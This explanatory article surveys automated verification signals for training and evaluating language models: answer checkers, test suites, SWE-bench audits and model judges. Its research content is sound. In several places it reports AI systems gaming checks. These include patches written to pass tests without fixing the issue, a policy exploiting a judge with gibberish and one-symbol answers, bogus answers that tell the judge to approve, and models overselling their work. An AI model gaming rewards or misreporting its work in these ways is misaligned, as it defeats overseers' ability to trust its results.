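# Automated verification signals for training and evaluating AI systems, and their use in alignment research

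## What a verification signal is

A verification signal is an automatic verdict on whether an AI system's output is right, made without a person judging the individual case. The verdict may come from a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, tests that run a piece of code, a second AI model instructed to grade the first, or a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only when every step follows. Developers now use such verdicts to train and measure large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants), especially in mathematics and programming, where checks are inexpensive to run. Verification signals also matter for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A model trained with a faulty check can learn behavior that the check wrongly approves, and anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research to AI systems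 needs a way to judge the results.

### What a reward does

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, some procedure gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a short cycle for language models: sample several answers to each of many questions, update the model towards the correct ones, then repeat with the same questions. No one has to show the model how to reach an answer, but the reward is the only thing in this loop that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, so training does not correct flaws that the reward misses.

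Besides training a model, the same kind of verdict can measure it or choose among its outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek used verdicts for both training and measurement in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It had a model put the final answer to each mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could check it, and it rewarded correct answers. During that training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Choosing among outputs requires no training, since one can generate many candidates and discard those that fail. Google's AlphaEvolve works roughly this way. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei describes it as a clever form of guess-and-check and gives a typical problem, finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of unit size. The chosen outputs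 can also be used for training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek had a partly trained model generate candidate answers and kept the best as material for the next stage.

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the signal is used. In a benchmark of a thousand questions, one mistake moves the score by a tenth of a percentage point. When a program searches thousands of candidates for one that passes, it may return one that passed by mistake. In training, the model learns to produce more of whatever passed, including outputs that passed by mistake.

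### Verifier, ground truth, reference and proxy

A verifier is any procedure that takes an output and returns a verdict or score without a person judging that case. Ground truth is whether the output has the property the designer cares about, and the verifier's result can differ from it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write $r^*$ for the reward the designer intends and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward the verifier returns, which is the only one of the two that affects training.

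A reference is the trusted item with which a verifier compares an output, such as an answer key or a test suite. Because someone has to write it, it can contain mistakes. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the property one cares about. For example, passing the tests is a proxy for being the program the customer wanted. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents (AI systems that write and change software on their own), argues that every verifier anyone can build is only a proxy for human intent. This seems right for software, since customers rarely know fully what they want, but it is less clear for a puzzle, whose designer may care only about the rules.

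What counts as ground truth depends on what someone decides to check. Suppose a pupil makes two errors that cancel and gets the right number. The pupil has succeeded if the teacher wants only the right number, but has failed if the teacher wants valid reasoning, and checking against an answer key would not catch that failure. Gupta and Joshi make this point about language models, and it means that nobody can state a verifier's error rate without first saying what the verifier is for.

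Verifiers differ in what they measure from the learned preference models that developers used earlier and still use. To build a preference model, developers collect pairs of answers with a label for the better one, usually from human raters, and train a model to predict the label for new answers. Using this prediction as the reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Like a verifier, a preference model runs without a person present. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called such a model "just a vibe check" in a passage that Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, because it gives high scores to the kind of response raters tend to like, which is a proxy for solving the problem.

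Lambert contrasts two prompts. Scoring a model's explanation of opportunity cost means weighing clarity, completeness and helpfulness, because there is no definitive right answer. But if the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a one-line program can check whether its answer is 77.

### Two ways of being wrong

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, $P(\tilde{r}=1 \mid r^*=0)$, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, $P(\tilde{r}=0 \mid r^*=1)$.

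People easily misread the false-positive rate as the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which can be far larger. Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 100 right, and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. It accepts 90 of the right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so a third of the answers it accepts are wrong, even though both error rates seem low.

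How easily a checker's verdict can be wrong depends on the task. For a completed Sudoku grid, a program can confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. It needs no reference solution, because the rules fully define a correct one. Its verdict can therefore differ from ground truth only if the program has a bug. For example, a checker that didn't compare the grid with the clues would accept any valid grid, and a model could pass every puzzle by submitting the same one.

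Suppose the task is a sum whose answer key reads "1/2", and the model writes "0.5". A checker that compares the two as strings of characters returns a false negative. The checker can compute both values instead, but its designer must then decide how much rounding to allow and whether 0.5 is still right if the question asked for a fraction. The verifier here checks only the final result, and its verdict depends on the reference answer and the rule for what counts as equal.

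A program can count the words in an essay on the causes of the First World War and confirm that its quotations exist, and a language model can score its argument. Each of these checks tests part of the essay or a proxy for its quality, and careful readers will disagree about the essay as a whole. For some essays, there may be no agreed ground truth to compare a verdict against, so "false positive" has no precise meaning.

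### When checking is easier than producing

The Sudoku grid also illustrates what Wei calls the asymmetry of verification, meaning that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving the puzzle requires trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid is trivial. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the extreme case of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product, which is practically impossible even though verifying an answer takes a split second.

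People can also create an asymmetry by doing work in advance. Wei observes that reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but a good set of tests can check any number of submissions quickly. An answer key does the same for competition mathematics. This shifts the labour to whoever writes the tests or the key, and their mistakes can make the checks wrong.

From this Wei draws what he calls the verifier's law. Training an AI system to do a task gets easier in proportion to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Verifiability here covers five properties:

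- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
- Scale: one can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: one can rank many solutions to a single problem by how good they are.

Karpathy made a similar point in November 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. He wrote that a system can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each.

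Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones of the past decade have every property on the list except continuous reward. This is weaker support than it looks, because people build benchmarks out of tasks they can grade, so the record contains few of the hard-to-check tasks needed for comparison. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same complaint and adds, anecdotally, that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* observes that current systems oversell their work and gloss over its gaps mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or awkward to check by program. This fits the law, but it doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of checkability, so it is hard to say which is responsible.

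Factoring is a more awkward case for the law. It is about as verifiable as a task can be, yet large products of primes still can't be factored in practice. This doesn't contradict the law, which covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", but nobody knows in advance which tasks those are, so no unsolved problem could ever count against it. The list of properties explains the difficulty better than the law does. A wrong pair of factors gives almost no hint of how to find the right pair, so factoring lacks a continuous reward. Wei suggests making up for all-or-nothing verdicts by averaging over many examples, but this works only if some attempts succeed. Gupta and Joshi note that in the most common training method, a group of answers that all earn the same reward gives the model nothing to learn from. The law is best read as a strong tendency among tasks that a model can already sometimes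 do.

### When checking is as hard, or harder

Wei notes that the asymmetry does not hold for every task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Verifying another person's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay did. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

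In computer science, the gap between producing work and checking it can be absolute. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. A customer need not accept every program, though, and can send back any whose behaviour is not obvious, which suggests that checkability depends partly on the form of the work. This helps less when work that looks fine may hide a fault. Confirming a security hole that someone has already pointed out is usually quick, but confirming that a large program has none requires ruling out every place where one might be.

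AI shifts the balance further by making work easier to produce. Martin Monperrus gives the example of scientific publishing, where a model can now generate a full paper in minutes but each submission still takes a reviewer hours. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". *The Verification Horizon* reports that for coding agents, too, verifying solutions has become harder than producing them.

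### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment researchers often describe these differences using the terms "crisp" and "fuzzy", from Jan Leike's November 2024 post "Crisp and fuzzy tasks" on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Tasks can also fall between these two extremes.

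Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it a picture of one. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the phrase "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Cost is separate from fuzziness. The diet question is fairly crisp, and a long trial could settle it, but the trial would be slow and expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues for separating such tasks from the rest, expecting AI to take them over much sooner.

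In a talk on *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike gave examples of fuzzy questions that developers already face, such as which of two responses is less offensive, or whether anyone was harmed during a long series of actions by an AI agent. The ground truth is "out there somewhere", in his words, but developers usually have to rely on proxies.

Asking experts the same question separately gives a rough measure of how fuzzy it is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with AI safety researchers, who scored model-written proposals for safety experiments. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After they had talked in pairs, agreement was 68%, counting only the judgements they held with strong confidence. The team then kept only pairs of proposals scored at least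 two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs with 77% agreement. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the human choice on 60% of these pairs. The filtering is reasonable for a usable benchmark, but it discards the comparisons on which researchers disagreed or felt unsure, so the result measures judgement on the crisper part of a fuzzy task.

### How the method got its name

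Rewarding a model for correct answers is an old idea, and Lambert calls it almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. From 2022 onwards, several groups tried it on language models, using known answers to mathematics problems or the results of running code. Lambert co-authored *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models, which introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024. The recipe kept the existing RLHF set-up but replaced the preference model with a verification function, which gave a fixed reward for a verifiably correct response and nothing otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could check.

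The smaller model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose modestly from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the larger model's score stayed at 93.5%.

Lambert recalls that the team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". He explains that this did not quite fit because a programming task has many correct solutions, so there is no single true answer to compare a submission with, and a function checks it instead. The name they chose also avoids suggesting that the verdict and the ground truth are the same thing.

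Scale made RLVR famous. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use this kind of training successfully, and DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. Its experimental model R1-Zero learned from rule-based rewards alone, with no human examples of reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models at this stage because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the intended task. The finished R1 also had to be helpful and harmless in conversation, so DeepSeek used preference models for it, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to construct.

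In a December 2025 review excerpted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in training language models. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines RLVR, in contrast to RLHF, as training on automatically checkable signals instead of models of human preference. The distinction has since become less clear. Gupta and Joshi describe developers extending RLVR to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where the verifier is often another language model with a list of criteria.

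## Answer keys and test suites

RLVR on mathematics usually compares the model's final answer with an answer key, and RLVR on programming usually runs the model's code against tests. When an answer checker makes a mistake, it is usually by rejecting a right answer, while a test suite's mistake is usually to accept a wrong program.

### From response to verdict

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes an answer checker as a program that extracts the final answer from the model's response, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form) and compares the result with the key.

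Suppose the key is "1/2" and the response ends "so the probability is 0.5." The grading program may look for a boxed answer or a set phrase, or it may take whatever follows the last "is". If it looks only for a box, it finds nothing and marks a correct response wrong. If it takes everything after "is", it gets "0.5." with the full stop attached. Normalisation should remove the full stop, along with stray spaces and dollar signs. The program then has to compare "0.5" with "1/2", which match as numbers but not as strings. It can also compare them symbolically, using an algebra library to check whether two expressions always have the same value. This method also handles pairs such as $\sqrt{2}/2$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$.

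Numerical comparison needs a tolerance, because a model may round. A common rule accepts an answer $a$ against a key $k$ when

$$\frac{|a-k|}{|k|} \le 10^{-4}.$$

This rule rejects 0.333 when the key is 1/3, since the relative difference is one part in a thousand. It accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000, even though 10,001 is wrong if the question asks how many ways some objects can be arranged. Xin found this fault in one of the checkers described below, which rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was under 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more.

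### An audit of four checkers

Xin measured false negatives without asking anyone to judge answers, by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or using a different command to draw the same fraction. A checker that rejects such a "certified equivalent" must be wrong. The audit applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. A few kinds changed the meaning on purpose, to catch false positives. The audit covered two configurations of math-verify, an open library from Hugging Face; a string normaliser from DeepSeek's work on mathematics; and a "cascade" that tries string, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn. Xin scored each checker only on the forms of answer it claims to handle.

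| Checker | Equivalents accepted, all reference answers | Equivalents accepted, answers from existing datasets only |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% |
| math-verify, LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% |

The second column matters because Xin generated 2,000 of the reference answers artificially to get enough sets and intervals. Without them, the spread shrinks from 41 points to 31. The low end hardly changes, but the top two checkers switch places, so the ranking at the top is not very reliable.

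Most of the failures did not involve hard mathematics. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in math-verify's default configuration. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}`, which is one half in LaTeX (the notation models usually use for formulas), but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. When equivalent answers differed only in using a fraction or a decimal, such as "1/2" and "0.5", the string normaliser rejected 25.4% of them and the plain-expression configuration rejected 19.1%. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer it could read, but it crashed or returned nothing on 12.7% of inputs. If the training code gives no reward after a crash, the crash has the same effect on training as a rejection.

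Two configurations of math-verify that differ in only one setting disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent answers. Papers that report a score on a mathematics benchmark almost never state this setting, so a gap of a few points between two papers' scores may come from the checkers.

These rates don't measure how often a checker fails on real responses, where stray newlines are less common than in the tests. Gupta and Joshi collect results from several studies of actual model outputs. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86–93% of the right answers. On general science questions they accepted only 35–58% of the right answers, probably because those answers more often contain words and units. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not a false-negative rate,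 and it will be high whenever a model gets most questions right.

### When the key is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the answer key is right. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, checked the reference solutions of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks that was long the standard test of code generation. They found 18 defective solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, was missing a pair of brackets. As a result, it applied the 30-day limit for April, June, September and November to every month and rejected 31 December 1999. None of the task's original tests exposed the error.

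Gupta and Joshi report similar problems from a study by Zhu and Kang. Of the sampled tasks, which ask a model to turn a question into a database query, 62% had annotation errors. To get deliberately wrong labels, Zhu and Kang also used answers that a checker had marked wrong, but 16.4% of these were correct because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

A wrong answer key always rejects the right answer, but it accepts a wrong answer only if the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. That is unlikely for an arithmetic slip and more likely for a popular misconception.

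### What a passed test establishes

A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. If the test passes, the program behaved correctly on that input, but it may still fail on others. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, which is too many to test, so only a proof could cover them all.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT had to write a program that returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. Its program sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The elements happened to come out in the right order on HumanEval's inputs, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

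Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, put the point in terms of sets of behaviour. Let $B(T)$ be the behaviour that the tests check, $B(P)$ the behaviour that the task description requires, and $B(G)$ everything that the reference solution does. For a well-made task

$$B(T) \subseteq B(P) \subseteq B(G).$$

Passing the tests guarantees agreement only on $B(T)$, so a program can still be wrong anywhere in $B(P) \setminus B(T)$. The reference solution also does things the task doesn't require, such as wording an error message in a certain way, and a program that omits them is not wrong. Real tasks can violate either inclusion in the chain. HumanEval's reference date function did not do what its task required, so $B(P)$ was not contained in $B(G)$. Tests can also check for behaviour that the description never mentions, in which case $B(T)$ is not contained in $B(P)$ and the tests reject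 correct programs.

### Longer suites for short programs

Liu and colleagues extended HumanEval's tests. They had ChatGPT propose about 30 inputs per task, automatically altered those to produce many more, and compared each program's output with that of a corrected reference solution. The average number of tests per task rose from under 10 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models that had not beaten ChatGPT on the old tests beat it on the new ones.

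The models are obsolete, but a side result about test selection is still useful. The same group cut the suite down to about 16 tests per task, keeping those that reached new branches of the code, caught planted bugs or caught wrong programs written by other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the short suite, almost the same as on the long one, so the choice of inputs mattered much more than their number.

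Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of basic Python problems often used for training. MBPP has an average of 3.1 tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, has 105.4. Zhang sampled solutions from a small model before training it, and 15.30% of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

The 15% figure overstates how many accepted programs were wrong, because some of the extra tests are faulty. While training the model on the original tests, Zhang collected all 2,821 of its programs that earned a reward and then failed the extra tests. Under written rules that a person had approved, 47.57% of them were wrong (with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%). Most of the rest failed because an extra test was mistaken, used an input that the task rules out, required a convention that the task does not state, or hit a time limit. Under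 Zhang's first version of the rules, the share was 68.84%, and it fell each time closer reading cleared more programs. Extending a test suite therefore removes false positives but adds some false negatives, so the raw difference between two suites overstates how many wrong programs the shorter one accepted. Rewarding wrong programs had little effect on the small models that Zhang trained.

Rewarded programs failed the extra tests far more often on tasks where the sampling had revealed a weak suite (45.9%) than on the other tasks (2.1%). Someone repairing such a dataset can therefore find most of the problems by sampling a few solutions per task before training.

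### SWE-bench Verified

HumanEval and MBPP tasks involve writing single functions, while SWE-bench, from 2023, involves changing real software. Each SWE-bench task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the issue and the old code and writes a patch (a change to that code). The patch succeeds if it passes both the tests that the old code failed because of the issue and the tests that the old code already passed.

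OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked. According to *UTBoost* (2025), 93 professional developers did the checking. They looked mainly for unfair tasks, those with vague descriptions or with tests that a correct patch could fail. Their checks largely did not address tests that an incorrect patch could pass.

Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm that their own patch works, and have no reason to anticipate how someone else's might fail. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, added tests for code near the patch that no existing test ran. They also had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, then added tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches by leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.80%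 to 62.20%, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

In the main example from Yu and colleagues, whether a patch is wrong depends on what one counts as required. Developers of the web framework Django wanted to pass a database password to another program in a new way that accepts only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches by AI agents do not, and they break if someone has set the password as a number. The original tests used only a text password. Yu and colleagues call these patches wrong, but the issue as they summarise it doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a reviewer might reasonably call the conversion a refinement.

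Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many tasks had tests that a deliberately wrong patch could pass. Rajan gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the relevant tests and the start of the correct patch, and told it to pass the tests without solving the issue. One of the patches that passed just returned the value that the test expected. The first version of the paper reported success on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which Gupta and Joshi and others have cited as 28.5%. Rajan has since corrected the figure to 11 of 49, or 22.4%, because on three of the 14 tasks the only "wrong" patches that passed were in fact the correct fix.

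The corrected number still depends on the attacker, what it can see, and which failures count. A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of the same tasks, and on 32.0% when it could not see part of the correct patch. Counting only patches that go wrong on an input described in the issue lowers Sonnet 4's rate to 8.2% and Sonnet 5.5's to 21.8%. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the 12 projects. The audit shows that a motivated attacker can get past many of these suites, and that a more capable attacker gets past more of them. It does not measure how often an honest but incorrect attempt passes.

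### Why OpenAI stopped reporting it

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that the tests still reject correct work. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the task description.

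A task from the code checker pylint illustrates the first fault. The task is to make a diagram tool take account of type annotations. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers' own patch happened to contain, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails before any test runs. A task from the algebra library SymPy illustrates the second fault. The pull request fixed three separate issues. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

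OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Even at that minimum, a model that solves every fair task might not score much higher than the best published result, which had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

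The other reason is contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks and their solutions in training. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one correct patch exactly, and models from Anthropic and Google recalled others. The two problems reinforce each other, because a test that requires an unstated name is nearly impossible to pass by reasoning from the description but easy to pass by remembering the patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that isn't named in the issue and correctly guessed which Django release had introduced it.

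OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark of the same design, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that check too little, and engineers named that as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. According to Rajan, the maintainers then spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 could still write a wrong patch that passed the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

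The research group Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified, using the 484 tasks that work on its systems. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a major upgrade in February 2026 to the software that models use to attempt them.

### How many passing patches are wrong?

Recent estimates of how often passing solutions are wrong differ widely. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 passing runs by frontier models on five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. For each run, an AI agent listed the task description's requirements, wrote tests for those the model's patch might break, and kept only the tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent removed tests that demanded more than the description did. In 34.4% of the runs, the patch failed at least one remaining test. Counting those runs as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

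On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues' method refuted 43.5% of passing runs. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches on the same benchmark and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two samples come from different models and runs, but that can hardly explain an almost fiftyfold difference. Rajan found that 542 of the patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on something that the instructions state. Two AI reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. The two studies may well have found similar rates of departure from the reference but counted different departures as faults. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. Yao and colleagues' figure seems more likely to be too high than too low, given how many of Zhang's apparent failures turned out on inspection not to be failures. In both studies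 AI models made the final judgement on each patch, so a sample judged by the projects' own maintainers would help resolve the disagreement more than another automated audit.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

An answer checker accepts an answer only if it can match it to the key, so a correct answer in a form the checker's author did not foresee becomes a false negative. A wrong answer passes only if it happens to match the key's value, which is rare when the answer could be any number. A test suite, by contrast, accepts a program unless a test fails, so any fault the suite's author did not foresee becomes a false positive.

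The same reasoning predicts the exceptions. If a question has four options, a random guess matches the key a quarter of the time, so the answer checker produces many false positives. A test that imports `get_annotation` rejects correct code that uses a different name, just as a string comparison rejects a correct answer written differently. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the direction of a checker's error depends more on what it examines and who built it than on the family it belongs to.

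People and models make different mistakes when they write tests. The developer who submits a pull request knows that the patch works and writes tests around it, which leaves gaps and adds accidental requirements. A model that writes tests from a description may misunderstand the software. For some of the audited tasks, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block patches designed to cheat, then ran each test on the correct patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) were defective because they failed on the correct patch. In a separate run, one faulty test asserted that a Django function decodes special characters when it is meant to encode them, and another passed the same argument twice and crashed. Adding such tests uncorrected to a suite that accepts some wrong patches would make it reject every correct one.

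Running each new test on the correct patch catches this with almost no extra work, but it does not show that the test rejects the wrong patch. A language model judged whether tests screened this way would reject the wrong patches they targeted. Of the 42 approvals that Rajan could check, 16 were mistaken because the targeted patch also passed the test. The remedy is to run each test on both patches and keep it only if the correct patch passes and the wrong one fails. In later work on a public training set, Rajan obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

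All of this relies on the reference patch being right. In the same training set, Rajan found 15 patches that behaved differently from the reference because they followed the written issue more closely.

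## Model judges, rubrics and step-by-step grading

A judge is a language model used as a verifier, and it can read a response in any form. Developers use judges where answer checkers reject too many correct answers, and for work that has no answer key, such as essays or medical advice. They also train models to grade the individual steps of an argument.

### What each signal needs and checks

A reference-based judge receives a question $q$, a reference answer $a^*$ and a response $o$, and decides whether the response matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as

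$$J(q, a^*, o) \rightarrow \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}.$$

Such a judge needs the same answer key as a rule-based checker, but it can also recognise matches that depend on meaning, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Without the key, the accuracy of one judge, Llama 4 Scout, fell from 90% to 74% in *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

A rubric judge receives a list of criteria written for the particular prompt, each with a weight, and decides which ones the response meets. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

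$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 if not. Suppose a question about a child's fever has three criteria: the answer says when to see a doctor (weight 5), gives the maximum dose of a medicine (3) and explains what causes fever (2). A response that the judge credits with the first and last earns 0.7. Someone, often another model, has to write a rubric for every prompt, but the question need not have a single right answer. The rubric can therefore cover qualities such as completeness or safety.

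A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Developers usually train it on solutions with labeled steps, and it can then grade new solutions without an answer key. It could catch a solution that reaches the right answer only because two errors cancel, and it could give partial credit to one that fails only in the last line.

### Rules and judges in mathematics

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared rule-based checkers with model judges, first on a fixed set of 8,000 model responses to mathematics questions and then as rewards in training. GPT-4o labelled each response in the fixed set right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample.

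The rule-based checkers' usual error, rejecting correct answers, became more frequent as the models being graded became stronger. Stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are often longer and can take more forms. On the hardest of the four question sets, the checkers accepted as few as 78% of correct answers.

On a broader benchmark of 2,000 responses, half of them correct, Yan and colleagues reported an accuracy of 93.15% for GPT-4o as a judge and 45.9% for the rule-based library math-verify. Rejecting every response would have scored 50%, so the benchmark presumably counted answers the library could not process as mistakes by the library. Many of these were multiple-choice or text answers, on which the library did very badly. The judges did less well on a second, hard set of 1,000 responses, chosen because leading models disagreed about them. GPT-4o scored 72.6% there, and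 rejecting everything would have scored 70.9%. Zhao and colleagues measured 84.3% for GPT-4o on the benchmark's hard set, so the prompt or the version of the data probably matters a lot.

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods for training. A rule-based checker graded every response, and a small judge with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked only those the rules had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with rules alone. The judge increased training time by about a quarter. On general science questions, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

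The team then fine-tuned the small judge to verify answers. Among the responses that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Yet it worked less well as a training reward. The policy's best benchmark average was only 55.6%, and after about 450 training iterations the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell. The policy had started to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, which the judge accepted. The judge's score on the fixed test set had not revealed this weakness because that set contained ordinary attempts at the questions.

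### Why discriminative judges held up better

The fine-tuned judge was generative, so it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a discriminative judge gives the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds on bogus answers, including empty symbols, gibberish and text instructing the judge to approve. Across the six types of attack they report in most detail, the fine-tuned generative judge accepted between 10.6% and 35.0% of the answers, while a discriminative judge called xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1%. When they then used xVerify-3B as the judge in a training run, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and the policy's accuracy did not collapse.

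They suggest two reasons for the difference. A bogus answer can steer the reasoning that a generative judge writes, and so its verdict. A discriminative judge learns only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text. The first reason can't be the whole explanation, because most of the judges Zhao and colleagues tested were told to answer only yes or no, and several of them still accepted empty responses most of the time. In the same study, letting a judge reason in writing and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. It raised the share of contentless responses that Qwen2.5-7B accepted from 12.6% to 40.4%, but lowered the share for the larger Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that was fine-tuned on graded responses and gave its verdict directly accepted only 1.1%. Training on labelled right and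 wrong answers therefore seems to matter at least as much as leaving out the reasoning.

### Responses with no content

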